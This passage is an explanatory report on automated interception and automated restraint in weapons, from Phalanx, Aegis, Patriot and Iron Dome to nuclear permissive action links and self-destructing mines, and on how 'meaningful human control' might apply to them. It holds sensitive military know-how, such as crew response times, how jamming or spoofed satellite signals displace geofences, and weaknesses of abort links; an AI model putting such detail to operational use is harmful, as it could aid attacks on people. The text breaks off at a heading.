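# Automated defence and automated restraint in weapons, and whether meaningful human control applies to them

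## Three things an automated weapon function can do: attack, intercept, hold back

For decades armed forces have used weapons that strike without a person picking the target. The crudest kind is the mine, which explodes when something touches it or comes near. Newer kinds carry radar, heat sensors and computers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the humanitarian law of armed conflict, calls all of these autonomous weapon systems. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* applies the term to any weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC points out elsewhere that air-defence systems can meet this definition, although they generally run on simple rule-based software rather than artificial intelligence.

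States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) notes in its explainer *What are LAWS?*. UNODA also notes that the most common weapons with autonomous functions are defensive. This complicates any rule written with attacking machines in mind. Three cases show how different these functions can be.

The first is a drone carrying a warhead. Its crew sends it to circle over a stretch of road until an operator or its own sensors find something to hit. UNODA calls such weapons loitering munitions and dates the earliest to the 1980s. If the crew leaves the search to the sensors, the software compares their readings with a target profile, the sensor pattern (heat, shape, speed) that the system treats as a target. Here the profile is that of an armoured vehicle, and when a vehicle matches it, the drone dives. The crew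 chose the road and the type of target, but nobody chose that particular vehicle. Used this way, the drone is an *initiating system*, meaning a weapon that selects and strikes a target that is not itself an incoming attack, without a human choosing that target. The term applies regardless of who started the war, so a drone that destroys an invader's tank on the defender's own soil is still an initiating system.

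The second case is *automated interception*, the automatic use of force against an attack already under way, typically an incoming missile, rocket, shell or drone. Navies already have guns that do this. The ship's radar detects a missile, a computer works out that it is heading for the ship, and the gun turns and fires.

In the third case, the automatic function stops a weapon from firing. For example, a gun crew works near a hospital, and the fire-control software stores the hospital grounds as a protected zone. If the gun is aimed so that a round would land inside the zone, an electronic lock cuts the firing circuit and pulling the trigger does nothing. This is *automated restraint*, a function that can block, limit or end a use of force but is not meant to start one. A speaker at an expert meeting, reported in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), described two ways to build it: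 programming a machine to do anything except a list of forbidden actions, or designing the hardware so that it physically cannot carry them out.

"Restricting lethal force" could fairly describe both the ship's gun and the lock, but in different senses. The gun stops an attack by firing live rounds, and the rounds and wreckage come down somewhere. The lock keeps a weapon from firing. An interceptor may shoot at the wrong aircraft, and another speaker at the ICRC meeting reported instances in which a missile-defence system had misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. A lock may let through a shot it should have blocked, though somebody had already ordered that shot. It may also block a shot that soldiers needed to defend themselves, and people may die as a result.

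### The steps of an engagement

In the working definition that the ICRC used in 2016, a weapon searches for or detects an object, identifies it, tracks it, selects it and then attacks it. To compare the three cases, it helps to treat tracking as part of identification and to add two steps. These are the decision to fire, which comes between selecting and firing, and the abort, which can come at any point until impact.

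| Step | Drone against a vehicle | Ship's gun against a missile | Lock on a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors pick up a warm object on the road | Radar picks up a fast object | Sensors read where the barrel points |
| Identify | Software compares it with the profile of an armoured vehicle | Software compares its speed and course with the profile of an incoming missile | Software compares the line of fire with the stored zone |
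| Select | Software singles out this vehicle | Software singles out this missile, or the most urgent of several | No step: the lock has no target |
| Decide | A match triggers the strike | A match triggers the shot, unless the crew has kept approval for itself | The lock permits or blocks a shot that comes from elsewhere |
| Fire | The drone dives and explodes | The gun fires | The gun fires only if the lock permits it |
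| Abort | An operator with a working link may call off the dive | An operator may stop the gun, given time | A related function can end a strike after launch, for example by self-destruction |

The drone and the ship's gun go through the same sequence and differ mainly in their target profiles. Few things that civilians own or travel in match a profile based on the speed and course of an incoming missile. Profiles of ground vehicles can be much less safe. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to hit utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it.

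Either machine "decides" only in a loose sense, since it fires when a sensor reading matches a pattern. The ICRC insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. With an autonomous weapon, though, that person decides early, at activation, without knowing which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

The lock acts only after someone or something else has chosen a target and ordered a shot. Engineers often build restraint into an interceptor. C-RAM, a gun system that defends military bases against rockets and mortar shells, receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. A speaker told the ICRC meeting that its computer uses these updates to work out "engagement zones" and fires only within them. So a single weapon can contain one automatic function that shoots and another that limits where it may shoot,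 and a rule about human control might treat the two differently.

### How closely a person supervises

The mode the crew uses determines what a person can do during these steps, and one weapon may offer several modes. In the most restrictive mode, the system finds a target and waits for a person to approve each shot. Because a person chooses the target, a weapon in this mode is not operating autonomously in the ICRC's sense, however much computing goes into suggesting the target.

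In human-supervised operation, the system engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in use today have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Many are also fixed in place, and most operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers.

In the loosest arrangement, no person can intervene in time. Nobody may be watching, the radio link may have failed, or the engagement may end before the operator can react. The last case is hard to distinguish from human-supervised operation, because the operator may have a working stop button but no time to use it. Participants at the 2016 ICRC meeting asked whether rocket-defence systems leave realistic time for human intervention. A speaker answered that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. Limiting the periods of operation reduces the hours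 in which something can go wrong, but it doesn't give the operator more time to intervene once a shell is in the air.

For a lock, the matching question is whether a person can override the block, and how quickly.

### The rules of war that apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war whether or not a person fires the weapon. Three of its rules, which the ICRC explains in detail, matter most for these weapons.

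The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The commander makes this comparison before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable.

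Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include checking that the target is a military objective, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling or suspending an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, "attack" means any act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence. Applying the rules on attacks requires someone who can judge a particular situation. The ICRC holds that this must be a human, and that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must assess in advance every strike it might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active.

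### Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British NGO that works on legal and policy controls over weapons. In April 2013 it published *Killer Robots*, a short critique of UK government policy. A minister had just told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but found it too vague to test. Nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters of its mission, so on a generous reading every weapon is already under human control. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to rule out that reading.

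Article 36 was worried about a scenario in a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then authorises the attack. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the controlling system could be shown to assess the principles of IHL properly. It also acknowledged that distinction and proportionality would be particularly difficult for a machine. Article 36 objected that better software would not solve this, because in its view these rules require moral judgement from people who are free to obey or break them.

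Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over *individual attacks*, with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed an object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but in Article 36's account, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh and timely thought.

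The paper also discusses anti-missile systems on ships. It explains that defenders of these systems consider their use lawful because the operator both understands how the sensors work and controls where and for how long they are switched on. Article 36 did not call for the systems to be removed, but it complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits of place and time. It warned that without such guidance, automated weapons of this kind could gradually lead to less human control. The government had assured parliament in writing that "no planned offensive systems" would be able to prosecute targets without a human in the decision. That assurance does not cover the ship's gun, which is defensive, but a demand for human control over every individual attack seems to include it.

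UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people began to leave off its second half, "over individual attacks". It listed the readings that resulted: control over weapon systems, over the critical functions of autonomous weapons, or over individual attacks. The choice matters a good deal for a firing lock, because the lock is plainly part of a weapon system, but when it works there is no attack for anyone to control.

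Governments have debated these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. UNODA describes it as a framework convention, with the prohibitions in separate protocols. There are five so far, on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. States can add a protocol when a new kind of weapon appears, which is why they took up autonomous weapons there. According to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, informal expert meetings ran from 2014 to 2016, and in 2016 the parties replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the GGE is a forum of states in which every party to the convention has a seat. In 2018 and 2019 it adopted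 eleven guiding principles, which reaffirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons.

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In November 2026 its Seventh Review Conference failed to open treaty negotiations because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed them, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Geneva drafts of 2025 use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the older phrase "meaningful human control" is still current. The ICRC used it in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference.

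A negotiator who wants to write human control into law therefore has to say which functions it applies to. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system includes the ship's gun. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation, rather than in selecting targets and applying force. A firing lock seems to be another such function. But defining the weapon does not settle whether the demand for meaningful human control covers automated interception, in which a machine uses force only against an attack already under way, or automated restraint, in which a machine can prevent or end a use of force but cannot begin one.

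## How automated interception works

Engineers automated air defence long before the debate over autonomous weapons began. Bell Laboratories and MIT's Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) counted at least 89 countries with such systems and found that they still work on the same principle as the Mark 56, with a computer aiming at the point the threat is about to reach.

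### From the first echo to the kill check

A warship detects an incoming missile by radar, which sends out radio pulses and picks up their reflections. A single echo gives little information, so a computer links successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of an object's position, speed and course. On US Navy cruisers and destroyers, this happens in Aegis, the combat system that connects a ship's radars and weapons. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) explains that Aegis merges data from several sensors into one track file for each object.

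Next the computer evaluates the threat. According to SIPRI, Phalanx, the US Navy's short-range gun, checks whether an object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path, and whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit. The gun engages only objects that pass all three tests, and the crew can adjust the speed limits by hand. None of the tests establishes what the object is. Larger systems therefore add identification friend or foe (IFF), which short-range guns seldom have. IFF sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. An answer confirms that the aircraft is friendly, but silence doesn't confirm an enemy, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

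If several threats arrive together, the computer ranks them, and a short-range gun usually fires at the most imminent one first. The next step is choosing a weapon. Most systems fire bullets or missiles, but some can also jam or deceive an incoming missile's sensors. In Watermolen's account of Aegis, operators select the weapon, while the software calculates when to fire and where the interceptor should meet its target. A guided interceptor receives course corrections in flight.

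The last step is the kill check, in which the radar keeps following the target to see whether it flies on, breaks up or falls. If it flies on and there is still time, the system can fire again.

### How many seconds a crew has

The time the crew has to respond is at most the distance at which the radar first detects the threat divided by the threat's speed. For a missile skimming the waves, the curve of the earth limits that distance. By the usual approximation, the radar horizon in kilometres is 4.12 × (√a + √m), where *a* and *m* are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. An antenna 10 metres up can detect a missile flying at 3 metres from about 20 km away. The times below are illustrations based on round numbers and do not describe any particular weapon.

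| Threat | Distance and speed | Time to impact | Human tasks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack drone | 20 km at 50 m/s | 400 seconds | Find it with a camera, call another unit, choose a weapon, approve the shot, try again after a miss |
| Subsonic missile | 20 km at 300 m/s | about 67 seconds | Compare the track with IFF and known flights, then approve or refuse |
| Supersonic missile | 20 km at 900 m/s | about 22 seconds | Approve or stop a shot that the computer has prepared |
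| Rocket fired at a tank from close by | 100 m at 250 m/s | 0.4 seconds | None; the crew made its decision when it switched the system on |

The crew gets only part of this time. If a gun has to open fire by the time the missile is 2 km away, that leaves 60 seconds against the subsonic missile and 20 against the supersonic one. Britain's Rapier missile system took six seconds from detection to launch, according to SIPRI, and allowing the same six seconds for the machinery leaves 54 and 14. If four supersonic missiles arrive at once, an operator who has to approve each shot gets three and a half seconds per missile.

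Attacks of that kind are the main reason given for letting the computer fire. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that American air defences have automatic modes to cope with raids that would overwhelm human operators. He adds that Aegis and the army's Patriot can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

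### Phalanx and C-RAM

Phalanx, a 20-millimetre rotary gun with its own radar, fires at missiles that have got through a ship's other defences. The U.S. Navy's official fact file, *MK 15* (2021), describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that can autonomously search for, evaluate, track and fire at targets, and check whether it has destroyed them. The basic capability is well documented, but the claim that it is unique is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's list of Dutch, Russian and Chinese ship guns that also operate autonomously.

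Before an engagement the crew chooses the mode and sets the speed limits. In automatic mode the computer picks the target, fires and judges the result, and an operator can override it. In manual mode the computer evaluates the threat and recommends firing, but the operator has to fire the gun. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, and at 4,500 rounds a minute the gun empties it in about 21 seconds, so a crew has good reason not to let it shoot at doubtful tracks.

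The current version, Block 1B, has a camera as well as radar. *Last line of defense*, from the manufacturer RTX, advertises control stations that let operators identify targets visually before engaging them. The navy's fact file confirms the camera and connects it with small boats, helicopters and drones. An operator may well have time to look at those targets, but a camera adds much less against a supersonic missile that leaves 14 seconds to respond.

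How crews use the gun is harder to establish. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally fire by themselves under supervision, because they are the last line of defence, but cautions that information on the rules of engagement is scarce. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British parliament, reports that the Phalanx guns on British ships can engage missiles in automatic mode "without immediate human supervision". This describes what the guns can do, but not how often British captains have allowed them to do it.

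C-RAM, the land version of the ship's gun, was developed to defend bases after a request from forces in Iraq in 2004. It combines the gun with separate equipment for detecting attacks, warning people on the base and passing on orders. SIPRI notes that it engages only incoming projectiles, whereas the ship's gun can also fire at fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes the difference to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing. Rounds that miss destroy themselves, which reduces the danger to people below, but some debris still falls, and the law on attacks has to cover that danger.

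A commander decides when to activate C-RAM, oversees it while it runs and can switch it off. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told the ICRC's 2016 meeting that C-RAM had shot down missiles and mortar shells in hundreds of attacks since 2005. Participants also heard that nobody had reported any collateral damage in eleven years. Both statements came from people presenting the system, and the second covers only reported harm.

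### Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx protects a single ship and C-RAM a single base. Aegis and Patriot have a much longer range and engage aircraft as well as missiles, so misidentifying a target can mean firing on a crewed plane.

The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) gives the radar's capacity as more than 100 tracks at once. Nobody could evaluate that many by hand in a hurry, so the crew sets up standing instructions, which the navy calls doctrines, and turns them on singly or in combination. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a research centre at Georgetown University, sets them out:

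- An identification doctrine labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, course and IFF response.
- A drop-track doctrine removes false tracks, such as weather, from the operators' screens.
- Auto SM, named after the navy's Standard Missile, picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, who then have to engage them manually.
- Auto-Special fires without any human action at threats that meet set parameters, although a person can halt the engagement.

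An Aegis crew can automate target identification but keep control of firing, or it can automate the whole sequence. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending themselves against anti-ship cruise missiles. CSET describes several sailors taking part in identifying a track, and they can do this manually even while the system is in an autonomous mode.

Patriot is a truck-mounted missile system with a radar range of over 100 km. Three operators typically run it from a control station, the only part of the unit with people in it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) describes two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system classifies tracks, sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries and recommends what to do, and an operator makes the final decision on whether to fire. In automatic mode, the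 system carries out the whole process.

In automatic mode, Patriot's operators can still halt an engagement before launch or abort a missile in flight (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, objects that this mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence its course. One of the contractor's engineers told him that its control logic came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit by mistake, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where other aircraft fly.

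The army has changed its policy on the automatic mode more than once. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the army's guidance was not to use it. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and by 2002 it was the default in official guidance, as CSET found. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, commanders who wanted a further check before firing had their units put the launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. By August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the army had stopped using the automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, although the equipment still has it.

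This is hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for people to take part in directly. A missile travelling at 1,500 m/s, again as an illustration, covers 100 km in 67 seconds. The launcher may need up to nine seconds to get ready, and the interceptor needs time to reach the target. An operator can approve a launch in the time that remains but would find it much harder to redo the computer's classification of the target, so the approval probably relies on that classification.

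### Iron Dome and the rockets it lets fall

Israel brought Iron Dome into service in 2011, mainly against rockets from Gaza and southern Lebanon. It protects a wide area, so it has to calculate where each rocket will come down, whereas Phalanx only has to calculate whether a missile will hit one ship.

The rockets it was built for are unguided, so once the motor burns out, only gravity and the air act on them, which makes their path predictable. If we ignore the air, a rocket at height *h* that is climbing at speed *w* will land in *t* = (*w* + √(*w*² + 2*gh*)) / *g* seconds, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². Multiplying *t* by the horizontal speed gives the distance it still has to travel. A rocket 2,000 metres up, climbing at 200 m/s and moving forward at 250 m/s, will land about 49 seconds later and 12.3 km farther on. An error of one per cent in the forward speed moves the predicted impact point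 by some 120 metres, which is enough to move it from a field to the edge of a village. A real system also has to model drag and wind, so it predicts an area rather than a point.

Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), in *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, call the area where a rocket is predicted to land the polygon. The system can intercept the rocket if the polygon includes places where civilians live, and can leave it alone if it is heading for open ground. The same calculation therefore determines both when the system fires and when it holds fire. It holds fire to save interceptors, but doing so by mistake leaves a town undefended. The method depends on the rocket keeping to its path, and a drone or guided missile can turn after the computer has made its prediction.

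People decide in advance what to protect, which SIPRI says can include civilian and military assets. It is less clear whether a person or the system makes the final choice during an attack. SIPRI, citing the manufacturer Raytheon, describes a system that suggests not intercepting a harmless rocket, while Richemond-Barak and Feinberg describe one that makes the choice itself. Both could be right, because SIPRI also says that the mode of engagement varies with the threat and the circumstances.

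Richemond-Barak and Feinberg give Iron Dome's success rate as 84 per cent in the fighting of November 2012 and 91 per cent in 2014. A speaker at the ICRC meeting put it at almost 90 per cent. Because Iron Dome deliberately ignores some rockets, these rates make sense only as shares of the rockets it tried to stop. If 100 rockets are fired and Iron Dome tries to stop only the 30 heading for towns, destroying 27, its success rate is 90 per cent even though 73 rockets land.

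A few scholars challenged the Israeli military's figures in March 2013. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg consider that challenge refuted, but they admit that the data are limited. Israel generally kept its media from publishing where rockets had landed, and both sides had reasons to inflate or shrink the numbers. In their own analysis, far fewer Israeli civilians died per rocket fired once Iron Dome was in use. This is better evidence than a count of interceptions because deaths are harder to misreport, but it cannot separate the effect of the interceptors from that of sirens, shelters and changes in the rockets. The military's percentages are best read as its own estimates. Patriot's record against the Scuds in 1991 is also disputed, and Richemond-Barak and Feinberg call its performance in that war disappointing.

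### Active protection on tanks

An active protection system defends a single armoured vehicle against anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled grenades. Sensors detect the projectile, a computer checks its speed and course, and the vehicle fires a small rocket or a blast of pellets to destroy or deflect it. Like Iron Dome, Israel's Trophy fires only if its computer calculates that the projectile would hit what it protects.

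SIPRI examined 17 models and found that every one could detect, identify, track, select and engage a projectile completely autonomously. It concluded that there was far too little time for a person to authorise or supervise the shot. The crew can decide whether to switch the system on and where to drive with it running. The older Soviet Drozd covered only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so its crew also had to turn the turret to protect another side.

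SIPRI quotes an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away. A missile travelling at 250 m/s covers only 75 metres in that time, so the estimate must assume a much faster missile or allow for other delays. By the same estimate, a system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. SIPRI had trouble finding detailed reaction times for most models, but it lists one German system at under a millisecond. The crew has no time to intervene at any of these reaction times.

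Combat evidence suggests that active protection helps. Israel reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when its Merkava tanks carried Trophy, than in Lebanon in 2006. The two campaigns differed in other ways, so Trophy may not account for the whole reduction. The US military worried that a vehicle might set off explosive rounds without warning and endanger nearby soldiers and civilians, and as of 2017 it had not fielded such a system.

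### Cheap drones and scarce interceptors

The long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities are slow compared with missiles. A drone at 50 m/s takes more than six minutes to cover 20 km, so a person usually has time to approve a shot. The drones are still hard to defend against because many come at once, night after night, and each costs far less than a Patriot missile.

Fighting in the Middle East has exposed the same shortage of interceptors. In TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages*, a former battalion commander recalls that American Patriot units and THAAD batteries, which intercept ballistic missiles at longer range, have rotated through the region since the mid-to-late 2000s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reports that stocks of interceptors for both systems are deteriorating dramatically,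 and that the army needs larger numbers of cheaper ones against drones. Replacements are slow to arrive, and the Congressional Research Service says Patriot deliveries to Switzerland could be delayed by four to five years. When interceptors are this scarce, a commander has to think harder about which threats to let through, a choice that Iron Dome's software already helps to make for rockets.

Ukraine has turned to interceptor drones, small aircraft that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. Typically a radar or an observer reports the attacker's position, and a pilot flies the interceptor towards it while watching a video feed. On some models, software steers for the last stretch, keeping the interceptor pointed at the target in the camera image. A person has already chosen the target by then, and interception is fully automated only if the software makes that choice too. Because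 an interceptor drone is a flying bomb with a camera, a crew could also use one against a helicopter or a truck.

Automated gun turrets shoot down cheap drones in much the same way that Phalanx shoots down missiles. A sensor finds the drone, and a computer turns a machine gun and aims ahead of the target, which soldiers find very hard to do by eye at night. Promoters of Ukrainian turrets such as Sky Sentinel advertise them as needing almost no human involvement. That is easy to believe of aiming, since automatic aiming is an old and proven technique, but it leaves unclear whether a soldier still has to approve each burst. A slow drone leaves minutes to respond, so an army that removes the soldier benefits more from needing fewer crew members than from responding faster.

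Older systems now use artificial intelligence too, though so far the navy describes it mainly as a radar aid. Watermolen reports that machine learning now speeds up the processing of Aegis radar data, filtering out background noise so that small drones stand out. This changes which objects appear on the operators' screens, but the crew still sets the doctrines that determine whether the ship fires at them automatically.

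## How automated restraint works

In Iron Dome and C-RAM, restraint is part of a weapon designed to shoot. Many other restraints are separate devices, some older than the digital computer. They act before the weapon fires, while it is in flight, or after soldiers have laid it and left. The table shows typical arrangements.

| Restraint | What it senses | Rule | If it fails | Who can override it |
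|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-fire zone or geofence | Own position, line of fire | No shot that would land inside the zone | The protection moves to the wrong place | Whoever may edit the map, sometimes the crew |
| Firing cut-out | Direction of the barrel | No shot while the barrel points at the ship's own structure | The gun falls silent, or hits the ship | Normally only technicians |
| Friend-or-foe interlock | Coded radio reply | No launch at an aircraft that answers correctly | A friendly aircraft loses its protection | An operator or commander |
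| Permissive action link | A code | The warhead cannot arm without it | The warhead stays unusable | Nobody without the code |
| In-flight abort | Target lock, position, time or a stop signal | Turn away or self-destruct | The weapon flies on, or breaks off a lawful strike | The operator, while the link works |
| Self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Usually elapsed time | Explode, or become inoperable, at a set time | The mine stays live | Usually nobody |
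| Self-deactivation | Nothing; a battery runs down | No power, no explosion | The mine stays live for longer | Usually nobody |

### Before the weapon fires

Software that enforces a no-fire zone needs the weapon's position, its direction of aim and the round's predicted point of impact. The zone must also extend beyond the site it protects, because a shell aimed just outside a hospital's wall could still kill patients. If a shell lands within 50 metres of its aim point and can wound people 150 metres from where it explodes, the zone has to extend at least 200 metres beyond the wall.

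A geofence is a boundary that a drone must not cross or release a weapon beyond. Many drones find their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. If false signals shift the drone's calculated position by two kilometres, a geofence meant to protect a hospital will protect an area two kilometres away from it. The geofence will also protect the wrong place if the hospital has moved since the map was made.

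Firing cut-outs are simpler. A warship's gun can turn far enough to hit the ship's own mast, so the cut-out tracks the direction of the barrel and breaks the firing circuit whenever the mast is in the way. The gun crew has no reason to override it, and the blocked directions need changing only if a shipyard alters the ship.

An identification friend-or-foe (IFF) interlock connects the IFF query to the launcher and blocks a launch at any aircraft that returns the right code. A missing reply does not block the launch, so the interlock protects only friendly aircraft whose IFF equipment works. It does not protect an airliner, which lacks the military codes, unless the system also checks civilian transponders.

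### Nuclear locks, and the conflict between never and always

A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon. According to War on the Rocks, someone has to enter the correct code before the warhead arms, and the lock is meant to keep warheads safe in transit and storage. The United States introduced these locks in the 1960s, after inspectors found nuclear-armed aircraft on allied runways in Europe with foreign pilots in the cockpits and, in one case, a lone American sentry as the only safeguard.

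The first locks had three-digit combinations, while later ones take up to twelve digits. On the most advanced types, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock will disable the warhead until a weapons plant rebuilds it. Without the correct code, the lock prevents the warhead from being used, whereas a friend-or-foe interlock allows a weapon to fire when it receives no reply.

Other devices guard against accidents rather than theft. A missile warhead may carry a sensor that keeps it unarmed until the sensor detects the acceleration, free fall and deceleration of a real flight. American designers also isolate the detonation system behind two switches, each with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of closing by mistake in a fire or crash. This keeps the chance of both closing within a limit of one in a million (0.001 × 0.001), but only if an accident that closes one switch is no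 more likely to close the other.

None of these devices can verify that an order to launch is legitimate. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes an enabling code, which unlocks the missile or warhead, from an authentication code, which proves that the person giving the order has the legal right to give it. A permissive action link checks only an enabling code. It separates the authority to use the weapon from the physical ability to use it, so a soldier or thief who has the warhead cannot use it without the code.

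The political scientist Peter Feaver called the difficulty with all such safeguards the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains why no level of safeguarding satisfies both demands. Weapons that are ready at a moment's notice are more likely to go off inadvertently, while heavily safeguarded weapons are more likely to be unavailable in a crisis.

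Many nuclear states require two people to act together at certain steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a single officer would launch without authority in one crisis out of 10,000 and would fail to carry out one valid order in 100. With two officers whose failures are independent, unauthorised launches fall to one in 100 million crises, but failures to carry out a valid order rise to about one in 50. Real officers' failures are not fully independent, since a false message that deceives one may well deceive the other.

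Armed forces have balanced the need to launch when ordered against the need to prevent unauthorised launch differently for different weapons. For decades, the US Navy did not use permissive action links (coded locks) on its submarines, because an enemy was unlikely to capture a missile at sea and a code sent by radio might not arrive. It relied on procedures that involved most of the crew, and only later added a coded control. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the unlock code for its land-based missiles at eight zeros for years. The Air Force has denied that crews ever used such a code. If Blair was right, the lock gave almost no protection, because the people in charge of it cared more about being able to launch when ordered.

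### Stopping a weapon in flight

A missile can end its own attack if its seeker loses the target, or if the missile leaves a permitted area or runs out of time. Crews can set Britain's Brimstone, an anti-armour missile, to search only within a chosen area, and it destroys itself if it finds no target there. Operators can also divert some missiles to an empty spot picked before launch, provided their link to the missile is working.

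A missile needs time to turn away from its target. If it accelerates sideways at *a*, it moves ½*at*² off its path in *t* seconds. At 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity, it needs two seconds to shift its impact point by 100 metres. If it flies at 300 m/s, the turn has to begin at least 600 metres before impact. Past that point the missile can still self-destruct in the air, but the debris falls on whatever is below.

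An automatic abort can help an attacker fulfil the legal duty to cancel an attack that is found to be unlawful. It can also stop a lawful attack, because smoke can break a seeker's lock as easily as a mistaken target can. If a missile self-destructs whenever it loses its radio link, an enemy could easily bring it down with a jammer. Designers therefore have a military reason to let the missile continue after losing the link, but that is the worse choice if the operator was trying to cancel the attack. It is harder still to automate an abort for when a bus drives into view, because the missile has to recognise the bus.

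### Mines that switch themselves off

Soldiers usually leave a mine after laying it, so its restraint has to work without them. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), a CCW protocol known as Amended Protocol II, defines three mechanisms. Self-destruction automatically destroys the munition. Self-neutralisation uses a built-in mechanism to make it inoperable. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

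The protocol sets reliability limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver from a distance, and for other anti-personnel mines outside marked areas. They must be designed so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that the two mechanisms together leave no more than one activated mine in a thousand working as a mine after 120 days. If 10 per cent fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up has to disable 99 per cent of the remaining mines to meet the second limit (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

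These are standards for design and construction, and mines may perform worse in the field. A dead mine still contains explosive and can look just like a live one, so deminers have to treat it as live. Most importantly, the timer limits only how long the mine stays active. Until it runs out, the mine will explode under a civilian as readily as under a soldier.

An army can do without the timer if it fences and marks the minefield, has soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before leaving. For these mines, the protocol effectively accepts either people on watch or an automatic mechanism. But an army driven out by enemy action is excused from guarding and clearing the field, which may then have neither safeguard. For remotely delivered mines aimed at vehicles, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible",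 and sets no percentage. States could also put off meeting the anti-personnel figures for up to nine years. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 went further and banned anti-personnel mines for its parties, with or without a timer.

### Arkin's ethical governor

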